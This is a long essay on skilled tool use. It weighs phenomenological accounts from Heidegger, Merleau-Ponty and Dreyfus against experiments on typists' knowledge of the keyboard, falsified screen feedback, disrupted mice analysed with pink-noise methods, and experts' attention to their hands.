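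Merleau-Ponty might welcome the finding that typists have no plan of the keyboard, since he said that an organist settles into an organ without making one. But a collection of separate procedures, each strengthened by repetition, looks more like the reflex theory he rejected than the single space he described opening up under the hands. He could cite the nine letters that were easier to find in words as a sign that the procedures aren't wholly separate, but this is weak evidence given the other 12.

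### Forgetting the layout and not noticing the keys

These findings would support the claim that the keyboard is transparent if attending to the keys while typing were enough for typists to know where they are. Typists can't say where many of the keys are, so it would follow that they don't attend to them.

The second step is wrong, because people often fail to remember the layout of things they look at. Stockner and colleagues mention research showing that people are poor at recalling the features of coins they handle every day, or the arrangement of buttons in the lift at work. Someone who rides that lift looks for the button each morning, so it is briefly in the foreground of their experience, but they still can't draw the panel in the evening. Stockner and colleagues point out that lifts and coins differ from keyboards, since nobody needs to remember the symbol on a coin to spend it,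 whereas a typist must in some sense know exactly where the keys are. This difference makes it more surprising that typists can't report the positions, but it has no bearing on whether they notice the keys.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Ready, Set, Type! Touch Typists Are Faster, But Not By Much* describes more direct evidence. Logan and his colleagues compared touch typists with people who type in their own way. The people with their own methods were nearly as fast and accurate, provided they could see the keyboard. They looked at the keys more, yet they were no better at recalling where the letters were. If looking at the keys doesn't improve recall, a typist's poor recall doesn't show that they type without looking.

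Explicit knowledge of the layout doesn't rule out transparency either. Many people can recite the top row from Q to P and are no less absorbed in what they are writing. They know the layout even when they are asleep, whereas transparency depends on where their attention goes while they type.

The recall experiments support a more modest conclusion. A typist who can place only 15 letters correctly but types nearly every word without error can't be getting the key positions from what they can report. Someone composing text therefore doesn't have to supply those positions and is free to think about what they are writing. Functional transparency requires this, but the experiments don't establish the rest of it because they don't measure how much cognitive control the finger movements take up. They also establish nothing about phenomenal transparency.

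### What kind of knowledge the fingers have

Merleau-Ponty called this skill a knowledge in the hands, and philosophers still disagree about whether it is literally knowledge. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. It argues that skilled action can't always depend on first considering a true statement about how to act, because considering a statement can itself be done well or badly. It would then need a further statement to guide it, and so on without end. On this view, typists have an ability rather than a hidden set of facts about the keyboard. When they type T and H and then say which way their fingers moved, they would be learning something new about the keyboard by observing themselves.

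Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. A person who knows how to type a T knows, of a certain way of moving, that it is a way for them to type a T. They know this under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means that they grasp the way of moving as something to do, and may be unable to describe it. Someone can know a fact under one mode of presentation but not another. A man who sees himself in a shop mirror without recognising himself may know that the person over there has a stain on his shirt without realising that the stain is on his own. Similarly, a typist may know where T is in a way that lets them type it but not in a way that lets them mark it on a diagram. On this view, the people who typed before judging the direction already knew the answer, and typing gave them access to it.

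Either reading allows for typists scoring 57 per cent on paper and 94 per cent at the keys, and can explain why they recall less when their hands are busy. The experiments do count against the theory that Merleau-Ponty attacked, in which typists apply ordinary facts about the positions of the keys too quickly to notice themselves doing it.

The readings differ more clearly when skill and explicit knowledge conflict. An English typist on a French keyboard can say at once that A has moved, and still types "qnd". If the typist's skill were knowledge of where the keys are, they would seem to hold two incompatible beliefs about where A is, a true one that they can state and a false one that guides their finger. Stanley and Williamson could reply that the typist still knows a good way to type an A on an English keyboard and is using it on the wrong machine. But they would then have to explain why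 someone who knows that the machine has changed keeps doing this for days. Ryle's reading is simpler here, since an ability takes time to retrain and needn't change as soon as its owner learns a new fact.

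## What happens when the keyboard, screen or mouse misbehaves

A French keyboard works properly, but some of its letters are in unexpected places for an English typist. Experimenters have gone further by removing the feel of the keys, putting false letters on the screen, and making a mouse pointer shake. The typists who saw false letters mostly noticed nothing wrong with the screen. We would expect otherwise from Heidegger's account, in which people start attending to equipment when it is faulty.

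### Typing without keys to feel

Crump and Logan (2010), in *Warning: This Keyboard Will Deconstruct*, took an ordinary keyboard apart. Removing the plastic keycaps left small rubber buttons that still gave way under the finger, and removing the buttons left a flat panel. They also tried a projected keyboard, in which a laser draws the keys on a table and a sensor registers the taps.

| Keyboard | Words a minute | Average time per keystroke |
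|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76 | 158 ms |
| Bare rubber buttons | 52 | 231 ms |
| Projected on a table | 43 | 279 ms |
| Flat panel | 30 | 400 ms |

The times per keystroke follow from the speeds, again at five characters to a word.

Crump and Logan concluded that skilled typing depends on physical contact with the keyboard from moment to moment, and that typists don't work from a precise internal plan of their finger movements. If they did, the feel of the keys should hardly matter. But when typists typed single words on three altered keyboards, they took on average 37 per cent longer to make the first keystroke, the intervals between keystrokes grew by 120 per cent and the error rate rose by 177 per cent.

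The two-loop theory attributes longer intervals between keystrokes to the inner loop, so the damage seems to fall mainly there. But the percentages exaggerate the contrast, because starting a word takes much longer than typing one letter of it. If these typists were about as fast as those in Yamaguchi and Logan's scrambled-word experiment, the first stroke was delayed by about 235 milliseconds and each later one by about 145. Typists with no key edges to feel have to find somewhere to put their hands before starting, which may explain why the first delay was so large.

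The lost feel of the keys can't be the whole explanation either. Neither the flat panel nor the tabletop has keys to feel, yet typists were much faster on the tabletop. Perhaps the panel responds only to a firm press in exactly the right spot, whereas the projected keyboard registers a light tap. Some of the lost speed is presumably due to unfamiliarity, since typists had spent years on ordinary keys and very little time on these surfaces. Giving them a month with the flat panel would show how much. Still, typists reached a respectable 43 words a minute on a bare table, so a large part of the skill survives without the keys.

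The experiment measured speed and errors, not what typists were attending to. Few typists could say much about the edges and resistance of the keys they use every day, but typists slow down badly when these are gone. This suggests that they can make constant use of how the keys feel without focusing on them, as we would expect from Polanyi's view that we rely on the sensations in the hand while attending to something else.

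### Taking credit for the computer's corrections

Logan and Crump made the typist's screen unreliable in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010). Their participants, 72 people by ScienceBlog's count, copied single words in three experiments. The screen normally showed the letters they typed, but the program occasionally altered them. Someone copying "sorry" might type "sorru" and see "sorry", which the researchers call a corrected error, or type "sorry" and see "sorru", which they call an inserted error. They asked typists whether they had typed the word correctly and measured their typing speed, because typists usually slow down after hitting a wrong key.

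| What the typist typed | What appeared on the screen | What the typist usually reported | Typing speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right word | Right word | Correct | Normal |
| Wrong word | Wrong word | Error | Slower |
| Wrong word | Right word (corrected error) | Correct | Slower |
| Right word | Wrong word (inserted error) | Error | Normal |

The typists based their reports on what appeared on the screen, but their typing speed depended on what their fingers had done. They took credit for the program's corrections and accepted blame for its mistakes. When typists in the last experiment were told that the program might be altering their words, they became better at recognising inserted errors as not their own, but they still tended to take credit for the corrections.

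Logan and Crump took the mismatch as evidence that the outer loop's check of the screen and the inner loop's check of the keystrokes are separate. On their theory, the inner loop's check changes the pace of typing without reliably affecting what the typist reports. People sometimes summarise this by saying that the body registers a mistake that the person doesn't, though on the theory the inner loop detects the mistake, not the fingers.

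When typists slow down after a wrong key, the cause is more likely to be some form of error detection than a misplaced finger or a lingering lapse. Either of those could delay the next stroke without the typist detecting anything. But people also slow down after errors in simple reaction tasks, where each finger rests on its own button and is never out of place. A misplaced finger may still add to the delay in typing.

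The typists' reports also need careful interpretation. Typists answered after seeing the word, and in all their years of typing, the letters on the screen had nearly always been the ones they typed. A typist who felt a slip and then saw "sorry" could reasonably decide that the feeling was mistaken. The reports show what typists concluded about the word, and some typists may have briefly sensed an error and dismissed it after seeing the screen.

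A later experiment by Snyder, Logan and Yamaguchi (2015), *Watch What You Type*, removed feedback instead of falsifying it, sometimes by keeping letters from appearing on the screen and sometimes by covering typists' hands with a box. Typists reported their errors more accurately when they could see the letters. But they slowed down after errors to the same degree whether or not they could see the letters or their hands, which supports the idea that this slowing doesn't depend on sight. They also took longer to start a word when they knew it wouldn't appear, and paused longer between keystrokes when they couldn't see their hands. The researchers think typists were more cautious because they expected to have less chance to check their work. So typists may adjust their typing to suit the state of the equipment, which takes some control even before anything goes wrong.

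Logan said that the illusions experiment revealed "a very tight coupling between intention and action" and suggested that conscious control is not an illusion. ScienceBlog contrasts this with research suggesting that experienced drivers' sense of conscious control is illusory. Logan has a point, because typists slowed down when their strokes departed from the word they meant to type, so their strokes were still being measured against that word. But they were quite often wrong about which words were their own work. The experiment is better evidence that intentions guide the strokes than that people know afterwards whether they typed what they intended.

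A fault draws attention to a tool only if the user traces the trouble to the tool. Heidegger's damaged tools stop the job, so the worker notices the damage. The false screen was also faulty, but it didn't stop anyone from typing the next word, and nobody noticed the fault. A typist who saw "sorru" presumably thought about their own typing, not about the screen. Similarly, many people who send a correctly spelled message from a phone don't know that autocorrect fixed the spelling.

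### Herding a dot with a shaking pointer

With the mouse, the fault was impossible to miss. Dotov and colleagues built a computer game in which a player uses the pointer to keep a moving dot near the centre of the screen, rather as a dog keeps a sheep in a pen. The dot runs away from the pointer. If t is the dot's position, p the pointer's position and n the number of the frame, then

t(n+1) = t(n) + a[t(n) − p(n+1)] + bη

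where η is a small random push, and a and b are constants that the researchers chose in pilot trials. The dot moves further in each frame the further it already is from the pointer. A player who stops moving the mouse will therefore see it escape faster and faster, as a pole balanced on a fingertip falls faster the more it tilts. The random push stops the player from simply pinning the dot down.

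In the first experiment, six students at the University of Connecticut each played six one-minute trials while counting backwards aloud in threes. At some point between 24 and 36 seconds into each trial, the pointer began to jump around its correct position, though it still roughly followed the mouse. It returned to normal after three seconds. The researchers had tuned the disturbance so that players could keep going, but two participants lost the dot.

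A sensor taped to the ring finger recorded how the hand moved. The researchers studied the pattern of small irregularities in the movement rather than its distance or speed. They think that a person who uses a tool smoothly forms a single system with it, in which every part continually influences the others. They call this an interaction-dominant system. A component-dominant system, by contrast, is made of separate parts with fixed jobs that pass results to one another. On their theory, interaction-dominant systems produce irregularities with a particular structure, called pink noise or 1/f noise. *The Over-Extended Mind* (Meacham and Prado Casanova, 2018) describes pink noise as variation that is neither random nor predictable.

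### How the fluctuation analysis works

Dotov and colleagues looked for this structure with detrended fluctuation analysis. They calculated the hand's sideways acceleration from its position, because a player has to push the mouse to correct its course, which changes its speed. This gave them a long series of N numbers.

The first step is to integrate the series by subtracting the average from every number and keeping a running total, so that y(k) is the sum of the first k results. The total climbs during a run of pushes to the right and falls during a run to the left.

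Next, cut the running total into consecutive windows of n samples each. Fit a straight line to the total in each window and subtract it, which removes any steady drift. What remains is how far the total wanders around its local trend. Square these remainders, average them over the whole series and take the square root:

F(n) = √[(1/N) Σ (y(k) − ŷ(k))²]

where ŷ(k) is the height of the fitted line at sample k. Then do it all again with other window lengths. F(n) increases with n, because a total that runs for longer can stray further from a straight line. In many signals it increases as a power of n,

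F(n) ∝ n^α

so a graph of log F(n) against log n is a straight line, and its slope is α.

If each push were independent of those before it, the running total would be a random walk, whose spread grows with the square root of its length. Lengthening the windows fourfold would then double F(n), and α would be 0.5, the value for white noise. When α is above 0.5, a push stronger than average tends to be followed by more strong pushes. When α is 1, lengthening the windows fourfold makes F(n) four times as large, and the signal is ideal pink noise. The strength of each frequency f in the signal falls off as 1/f^β, where β equals 2α − 1, so white noise has equal strength at all frequencies, and in pink noise the strength is inversely proportional to the frequency.

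Dotov and colleagues calculated α for five-second blocks, starting a new block every four seconds. Before and after the disturbance, the average α was reliably above 0.5, and the two periods didn't differ. While the pointer was shaking, α fell towards 0.5, but it was still above 0.5 by a margin that was only just statistically significant.

The researchers predicted that the pink-noise structure would be absent during the disturbance, but it only weakened. They think this fits Heidegger's view that a faulty tool is still equipment. That is a fair reading of him, but if the theory allows for either result, the experiment tested it less severely than the prediction suggested.

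The five-second blocks are also a problem because the disturbance lasted only three seconds. Every block that covered it contained at least two seconds with a working mouse, which probably made the fall look smaller than it was. And a five-second block can reveal memory over a few seconds at most, so the analysis detects "long-range correlation" only in a modest sense.

### Counting backwards while the mouse fails

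Hand movements can't show what a player is attending to, so the second experiment measured how fast players counted. Thirteen people at Franklin and Marshall College each played one trial while counting down from 400 in threes. The pointer misbehaved for six seconds, starting 30 seconds in. The researchers used video recordings to count how many numbers each person said in each six-second stretch.

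They left out four of the 13 people, two who let the dot escape and two who stopped counting and forgot to start again. Among the other nine, the counting rate fell sharply during the disturbance and then recovered. In a later paper the same researchers report that it was close to zero during the disturbance. Leaving out the two who stopped counting probably reduced the average drop, so the exclusions don't seem to have created the effect. Still, four is a lot to lose from a group of 13, and nine people who each played once are too few for a precise estimate.

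The effect is so large that there is little doubt about it, but it is hard to say where the players' attention went. Dotov and colleagues reason that attention is limited, so counting suffers when players must also attend to a faulty mouse. They concede that they tracked attention only indirectly and that other explanations are possible. An obvious one is that the game became harder. If the dot had suddenly moved twice as fast, players with a working mouse would surely have counted more slowly too. Without a comparison of that kind, the experiment can't separate attention to the tool from extra attention to the task.

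The researchers say the disturbance caused a profound shift of attention "to the herding task" in the two people who stopped counting. In Heidegger's terms, herding the dot is the work and the mouse is the equipment. A player who thinks only of the dot is fully absorbed in the work, and Heidegger would not have described that as the mouse forcing itself on the player's notice.

The follow-up study partly answered this objection. In *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand*, Dotov, Nie and colleagues (2017) again had people steer erratically moving objects to a target while doing a mental task, but disturbed the link between hand and pointer more strongly. During the disturbance, people steered less well but remembered features irrelevant to the task better than they did when the mouse worked. The researchers replicated both results in a second experiment.

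The memory result is better evidence than the counting. Being overloaded is enough to make a person count more slowly, but it wouldn't normally help them remember things they don't need. The disturbance seems to have loosened people's concentration on the goal, so that they took in more of what was around them. This is close to Heidegger's description of how a broken tool makes the workshop around it noticeable. But people may instead have looked around for the cause of the trouble and happened to notice other things. Both explanations fit the idea that breakdown widens attention, though neither shows that people became more aware of the mouse itself.

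The follow-up also measured participants' physiological responses and found that the transition doesn't necessarily produce stress, so stress can't explain all the changes.

The new title replaces "unready-to-hand" with "present-at-hand", which is hard to justify. In 2010 the researchers reserved presence-at-hand for a pointer that stopped responding altogether, when they thought players would give up on both the game and the counting. In the later experiments people kept playing, though badly, and still needed the mouse for the game, so the mouse was unready-to-hand however strong the fault.

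### Where pink noise comes from

The movement analysis has drawn more criticism than the counting, some of it from the researchers who did it. In the year after the first experiments, Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011), in *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*, conceded that a component-dominant system can also produce something like pink noise. For example, a player's hand may have a fast tremor, a slower sway and a gradual change in effort as the player tires. These could be independent of one another, each with its own typical timescale, and their sum would still look roughly like pink noise over a limited range. So finding pink noise doesn't establish that the parts of a system shape one another.

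A more basic worry about using a sensor on the ring finger is that pink noise appears in many places. Meacham and Prado Casanova describe an experiment in which people press a key when a signal appears and then release it, and the small variations in both the pressing and the releasing times contain pink noise. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mouse tracking performance*, mention reports of it in speech and music. If a hand's movements contain pink noise anyway, finding it in a hand that holds a mouse doesn't show that the mouse belongs to the same system as the hand. The mouse experiment would need a comparison with people who make similar movements without a tool.

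The fall in α during the disturbance may also have a mechanical cause. Nie and colleagues note that limbs have mass, so a movement once started tends to continue, and this alone produces positive correlations over short intervals. A player chasing a jittery pointer probably makes many quick corrections, which would interrupt these continued movements and lower α. The faulty mouse would then have changed how the person moves, but this would not show whether the mouse had dropped out of a larger system.

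Nie and colleagues tried to strengthen the case by reanalysing the recordings of the six students. Detrended fluctuation analysis gives one exponent for the whole signal, while multifractal analysis tests whether small and large fluctuations follow the same exponent. It repeats the calculation with the fluctuations raised to a different power q each time. Small fluctuations dominate the result when q is negative, and large ones dominate when it is positive. If the exponent changes with q, the signal is multifractal, and the spread of exponents measures how much it changes. The researchers regard a wide spread as a more reliable sign of interaction dominance than pink noise.

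The average spread was 0.236 before the disturbance, 0.202 in the stretch that contained it and 0.199 afterwards. The researchers had expected the spread to narrow, but the change was barely statistically significant. They hadn't expected the spread to stay narrow once the mouse worked again. They suggest that the disturbance was tiring, and mention that many participants found the two tasks taxing.

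This result doesn't fit well with the researchers' preferred interpretation. If the spread of exponents measures whether the mouse is ready-to-hand, the mouse was no more ready-to-hand after the fault than during it, even though players were steering normally and, in the other experiment, had gone back to counting at their usual rate. A simpler possibility is that the spread narrows as any trial goes on. The researchers found no effect of trial number, which is evidence against learning or fatigue building up across trials, but not against a drift within each minute. They had no fault-free trials for comparison. The analysis also used 15-second windows, so the mouse was working normally for at least 12 seconds of the "disturbed" window.

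### Mouse movements as a gauge of smooth use

Despite these doubts, later researchers have taken up the idea that the pattern of someone's mouse movements shows how smoothly they are using the mouse. Meyer and colleagues cite the 2010 experiment for this idea and apply the same analysis to ordinary play. They recruited 600 people online for a game in which players click on cartoon moles that appear in holes for 650 milliseconds each. They kept 364 after removing those who weren't using a mouse, barely moved it or failed simple attention checks.

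Most fluctuation analyses of movement use only one direction. Dotov and colleagues, for example, used only sideways movement. Meyer and colleagues analyzed both directions at once by treating each pointer position as a complex number, x + iy. They then compared how well the resulting exponent and a second measure predict a player's accuracy. The second measure finds the main patterns in the movements of the most accurate players and calculates how closely each other player fits them. It explained more of the differences in accuracy and was easier to interpret.

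As far as anyone knows, none of these players had a broken mouse. So if the exponent differs between good and bad players, it reflects skill or playing style as well as faults in the equipment. This limits its use as a measure of transparency, because a low value might mean either that the mouse is faulty or that the player is bad at the game. Comparing each person's values before and after a fault, as the 2010 experiment did, avoids the ambiguity that comes from comparing different people.

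### Tracking a bee with nothing to break

Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand, in *Bee-ing In the World*, object to how the 2010 experiment divides smooth use from breakdown. They asked ten students in virtual-reality headsets to keep their gaze on a black and yellow ball, the bee, as it wandered along a semicircular line. For the first 12 seconds, participants could see the bee and hear it buzz. Then it became invisible and they had to follow the sound. For another 12 seconds, without the participants knowing, the sound carried no information about direction. Then the directional sound came back, and finally the bee reappeared.

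The researchers analysed the angle between the participant's gaze and the bee, which depends on both the person and the bee, whereas the earlier experiment had analysed the hand. The exponent averaged 0.33 when people could see and hear the bee, 0.52 when they could only hear it, and 0.68 when the sound gave no direction. It fell back to 0.53 when the sound became directional again, and to 0.32 when people could see the bee again. The researchers took the low values to mean that people were correcting their errors on every timescale, and the higher ones to mean that errors persisted because people could correct them only slowly or not at all.

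So the exponent changed a great deal, in an orderly way, without any tool having failed. It also rose, whereas in the mouse experiment trouble lowered the exponent for hand movements. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different quantities. But they show that a shift in the exponent isn't specific to tool breakdown, and that its direction depends on what the experimenter records.

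Sanches de Oliveira and colleagues argue more broadly that a person is never cut off from the task, whether the bee goes silent or the mouse goes wrong. Someone with a faulty mouse moves it in ways that make sense as attempts to fix it or find out what is wrong, much as someone who has lost the bee turns their head to listen. The interaction between person and surroundings changes in character but doesn't end or degenerate. They prefer Merleau-Ponty's body schema to Heidegger's modes of equipment as a guide for experiments, because it applies to looking and listening as well as to using tools, and doesn't require deciding whether the mind extends into the mouse.

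The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Dotov and colleagues say that information about the mouse never stops reaching the player, and that the interaction becomes less complex but does not decrease in amount. They describe the mouse as changing from part of the means of solving a problem into the problem the player has to solve. Sanches de Oliveira and colleagues could accept most of that, but they overstate the fault. They say the pointer moved independently of the mouse, when it still roughly followed the mouse's movements. Their account better describes what players do during the fault and is arguably closer to Heidegger. But it leaves out the change that the counting and memory experiments were designed to detect. A player may stay engaged with the task throughout and still go from thinking about the dot to thinking about the mouse.

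Meacham and Prado Casanova, by contrast, think pink noise does indicate an interaction-dominant system, and that people can form such systems with digital tools. In such a system, nobody can separate the person's contribution from the tool's, so it becomes unclear who is responsible for the result. They therefore suggest that some interruption in the flow between a person and a digital tool can be a good design feature.

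The suggestion is sensible even if the inference from pink noise fails. Logan and Crump found, without analysing movements, that their typists took credit for words the program had corrected. A small mark beside each altered letter would have shown the typists which changes weren't theirs, but it would also have drawn their eyes from the next word. A writer might therefore want such marks while drafting a contract but not in a letter to a friend.

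## Whether experts attend to their hands

A faulty mouse makes a player think about the mouse. Hubert Dreyfus held that experts whose equipment works don't think about it or about their own movements, and do worse if they try. Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, thinks this is false of a great many experts. Typists are a good test case because an experimenter can tell them what to attend to and then time every keystroke.

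### From rules to absorption

Dreyfus based the claim on a theory of how adults learn a skill. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, set out the theory in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), a report that the US Air Force paid for. Stuart's later summary, *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004), begins with an instructor breaking the task down into features that a beginner can recognise without experience of the task.

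The Dreyfus brothers often used driving as their example. A novice changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number. An advanced beginner also goes by the sound of the engine. A competent driver has learned to notice more than anyone can deal with at once, so they choose a goal, such as arriving quickly, and pay attention to whatever affects it. On a wet bend, a proficient driver feels that the car is going too fast and then decides whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. An expert feels the same thing and eases off without deciding to. The brothers write in *Mind over Machine* that when things go normally, experts "don't solve problems and don't make decisions; they do what normally works".

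The 1980 version made a narrower claim. It listed the stages as novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery, and only masters stopped monitoring their performance and became absorbed in it. Later versions extended absorption to experts in general. In a 2007 debate with the philosopher John McDowell, Hubert Dreyfus went further and said that someone absorbed in a skilled activity has no sense of an "I" doing it.

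Dreyfus's best-known example from that debate is Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player for the New York Yankees. Knoblauch could still make difficult throws when he had no time to think, but he threw wildly when an easy ball gave him time. Dreyfus blamed the thinking, but a player who keeps missing easy throws is also anxious. One player's case can't show whether he threw badly because he attended to his arm or because he worried about missing.

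Dreyfus also makes claims about both deliberation and attention, and one can be true without the other. A golfer may have no doubt about which shot to play and still concentrate on keeping their wrists firm. The typing experiments mainly concern attention.

### Typing only one hand's letters

In *The Left Hand Doesn't Know What the Right Hand Is Doing* (2009), Logan and Crump asked skilled typists to type only the letters that belong to one hand. For the left hand, for example, "sorry" becomes "srr". The instruction slowed the typists markedly, and they made more errors.

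Logan and Crump tested whether naming a hand disrupts typing because of the strange strings that result, since typists are slow at anything that isn't a word. They marked the same letters with a colour instead of naming a hand. Typists left out the same letters and typed the same strings, but the colours did not disrupt their typing. In another experiment, naming a hand disrupted typing even when there was no keystroke to hold back, as with "regret", which the left hand types entirely.

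Logan and Crump explain this with the two loops. The outer loop supplies the word but doesn't specify which hand will type each letter. To obey the instruction, it has to monitor the inner loop's output, and it slows the inner loop down to have a better chance of stopping a stroke by the wrong hand. The timing makes this plausible, because someone typing 80 words a minute makes a stroke every 150 milliseconds, while people generally need about 200 milliseconds to stop a movement they have already started to prepare.

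But a colour also shows the typist which letters to type, whereas the name of a hand leaves them to work it out. *Different (key)strokes for different folks* (2016), by Ulrich, Lindsey and Logan, uses the same task to measure explicit knowledge of which hand types which letter. So part of the slowdown may be time spent working out which hand types each letter, which typists don't readily know, much as they don't readily know where the keys are. In that case the experiment is weaker evidence that attending to one's hands is harmful than its title suggests, though it would still show that typists normally manage without knowing which hand is at work.

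Snyder and Logan (2013) tried to separate the possible causes in *Monitoring-induced disruption in skilled typewriting*. Typists typed worse when they had to monitor details of their own typing, even if they only had to report them. They did worse still when they also had to hold back some strokes. Keeping other information in mind while typing did much less harm than monitoring for a report.

Experiments that hide the typed letters support the same conclusion. In *Watch what you type*, Snyder, Logan and Yamaguchi found that typists who couldn't see what they had typed left longer gaps between keystrokes when they had to judge whether each word was correct. They could judge only by attending to what their fingers had done, which the outer loop normally doesn't do.

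This is good evidence that fluent typists don't ordinarily monitor their separate keystrokes. If they did, an instruction to do so would have little effect on their typing. But they may still attend to their hands in other ways. Typists normally have no reason to care which hand presses the R, so the experiments made them attend to something they would usually ignore.

### Experts who watch themselves

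In a well-known 2002 experiment, Sian Beilock and colleagues had experienced footballers dribble a ball around cones and say, on hearing a tone, whether the inside or the outside of the foot had last touched it. The players dribbled more slowly than when they had to listen for a particular word instead. Montero objects that good players have no use for that information, so the experiment doesn't test the kinds of attention they have found useful. She makes the same objection to a whole family of similar experiments. Dreyfus's readers sometimes overlook that when the same players used their weaker foot, attending to it made them faster.

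In *Thought in Action* (2016), Montero argues that experts at their best often think about what they are doing. They plan, monitor and try hard. A dancer may attend to the line of her arm, which she feels from the inside, and adjust it. Montero also points out that experts keep trying to improve, and that it is hard to improve a movement one never notices.

Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain take a middle position in *Cognition in Skilled Action* (2016). On their "mesh" theory, deliberate and automatic control work together throughout a skilled performance. Deliberate control mostly deals with strategy, such as how fast to take the next bend, and automatic control mostly carries it out. As the situation gets harder, experts use more deliberate control and may apply some of it to their movements. For example, a driver can chat on an empty motorway but stops talking on ice. Christensen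 and colleagues think Dreyfus generalised from easy cases like the empty motorway.

Mesh is much like the two-loop theory, which also has two levels. The disagreement with Dreyfus is about what happens at the upper level when all goes well. Someone wondering whether "regret" is too strong a word in a letter to a friend is certainly thinking. Dreyfus could say that this person is an expert at typing but merely competent at writing difficult letters, so the thinking belongs to the letter writing. That seems a fair answer for typing. It is less convincing for a racing driver or a dancer, because nobody can easily say where the movement ends and the strategy begins.

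Stafford (2014), a psychologist, thinks typing doesn't fit the division between automatic and controlled action. It is fast and takes little effort, like a habit, but it is also flexible and serves a goal. In an experiment he ran with Çiğdem Kalfaoğlu, typists copied 100 sentences without seeing their output. Just before an error they typed at their usual speed, but the timing of their strokes became more variable. The same happened before errors they never corrected, so it doesn't seem to come from noticing the mistake. Kalfaoğlu and Stafford read the irregular timing as a loss of control. If so, fluent typing depends on some form of control that can lapse, which favours mesh over pure habit. But they measured only timing, and a chance irregularity in finger movement may cause errors without any change in the typist's control.

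Dreyfus replies to these critics that performers who say they were attending to their movements may be reconstructing what happened, or may have been attending because something had gone wrong or because they were practising rather than performing. In a partial concession, later versions of the model let experts deliberate about whether they are seeing a situation in the right way, as distinct from calculating what to do next. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), answering the psychologist Fernand Gobet, don't deny that chess masters calculate. They say that calculating works in chess because a position is complete and objective, so a player can judge a future position as readily as the present one. But they conclude that the calculation isn't crucial, because strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move.

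The chess reply shows that masters can play without long calculation, though it doesn't show that they play as well without it. The reply about memory is somewhat convincing, but it applies equally to performers who report being absorbed and thinking of nothing. The reply about practice and trouble is the weakest. A quartet on stage is always adjusting to small things the players didn't expect, so if every adjustment counts as trouble, the theory applies to hardly any performance.

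*What is skilled coping* used interviews with a professional string quartet to test Dreyfus's claim that experts normally act without thought. The players described states that ranged from highly reflective to almost trance-like. The paper concludes that skilled coping, Dreyfus's term for expert action, is a series of connected mental states rather than one distinct phenomenon, and that he was wrong to oppose it to reflection. The study covers only four musicians, and Dreyfus's doubt about memory applies to their reports. Still, they described playing without thought as one of several ways they play, which is some evidence against his claim.

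### Piano keys and computer keys

Musicians and typists both press keys quickly in a learned order, but they may differ in whether they attend to their hands. Palmer and Smykovskyi (2025) compare the two skills in *Memory Constraints in Motor Sequences* and point out that the rhythm and pressure of a pianist's keystrokes are a large part of what the audience hears, while a typist's don't affect what the text says.

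A pianist who thinks about how softly to press a key can be thinking about the music, while a typist who does the same can only be thinking about the keyboard. This difference may explain much of the disagreement over expertise. The critics' favourite examples are dancers and string players, whose performances consist partly in how they move, but a typist's movements leave no trace in the finished letter except mistakes.

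If this is right, the harm should depend on what the musician attends to. Palmer and Smykovskyi propose an experiment in which musicians attend to something like how often they use each finger. They expect this to disrupt skilled players more than less skilled ones, as it does with typists. A condition in which players attend to the loudness of each note would be worth adding. Both conditions direct attention to the same fingers, but only loudness is part of the musician's work.

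There is also evidence that skilled players can control touch without attending to it. According to Palmer and Smykovskyi, pianists playing a piece they know well keep nearly the same timing and loudness when experimenters take away the sound, so they can't be adjusting each note by listening to the last one. An expert cellist recalled a piece by its sections and expressive moments, which suggests that skilled players attend to certain landmarks and play the notes between them automatically. This fits the mesh account quite well.

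Musicians are also less able than typists to slow down and check, because they can't delete a wrong note and pausing would throw the other players out of time. In an experiment by Pfordresher and Beasley, adults without piano training learned simple melodies on a piano that sometimes sounded the pitch from two presses earlier. They blamed themselves for errors that the experimenters had introduced, just as typists do when the screen shows a false letter.

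*Ways of the Hand* (1978) is the sociologist David Sudnow's detailed account of learning jazz piano as an adult. At first he had to look for each note of a chord and arrange his fingers on it. After some months his hand could form the chord without his looking. Improvising took much longer. He memorised scales and phrases from his teacher and played them in suitable places, but it didn't sound like jazz, because he was following routes he had learned instead of aiming for sounds he wanted. Eventually his hand began to aim at the sounds. He could look down and watch it play, but he was no longer directing it key by key.

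Dreyfus admired Sudnow's book and wrote a foreword for its 2001 edition, and the change from places to sounds resembles Dreyfus's path from rules to absorption. But Sudnow got there by watching his hands closely for years, and he still looked at them once he could play, though he says his purpose in looking had changed. He may have been unusually well suited to noticing his hands, since he set out to describe them, and one person's self-observation can't settle what other pianists attend to. His *Talk's Body*, published the year after the book first appeared, compares the piano with the typewriter.

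### Typists who look down

The two-loop experiments used mostly touch typists, and many other people type quickly while looking at the keys. Ulrich, Lindsey and Logan explain the difference by two laws of movement and choice. According to Fitts's law, the time to move a finger to a key depends on the distance D and the width W of the key:

T = a + b log₂(2D/W)

According to Hick's law, the time to choose among n equally likely options is

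T = c + d log₂ n

where a, b, c and d are constants that experimenters estimate from people's performance. Take a key 19 millimetres wide. Moving to the next key makes the logarithm in Fitts's law 1, and moving five keys along makes it 3.3. A person who types with more fingers therefore has shorter distances to cover. But choosing between two fingers makes the logarithm in Hick's law 1, and choosing among eight makes it 3, so more fingers also mean a harder choice. Practice reduces the cost of choosing, provided the same finger always presses the same key. A typist who uses many fingers consistently gets short movements and easy choices together.

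Ulrich and colleagues compared 24 people who used the standard fingering with 24 who used some method of their own. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the standard typists averaged 80 words a minute with about 94 per cent accuracy, and the others 66 words with 83 per cent. (WPLN, a Nashville radio station, gives 72 words for the second group, perhaps from a different test.) The second group got steadily worse as the researchers first put stickers over the letters and then a box over the keyboard and hands. Every participant had had some formal training, so the second group had learned at least part of the standard method before typing in another way.

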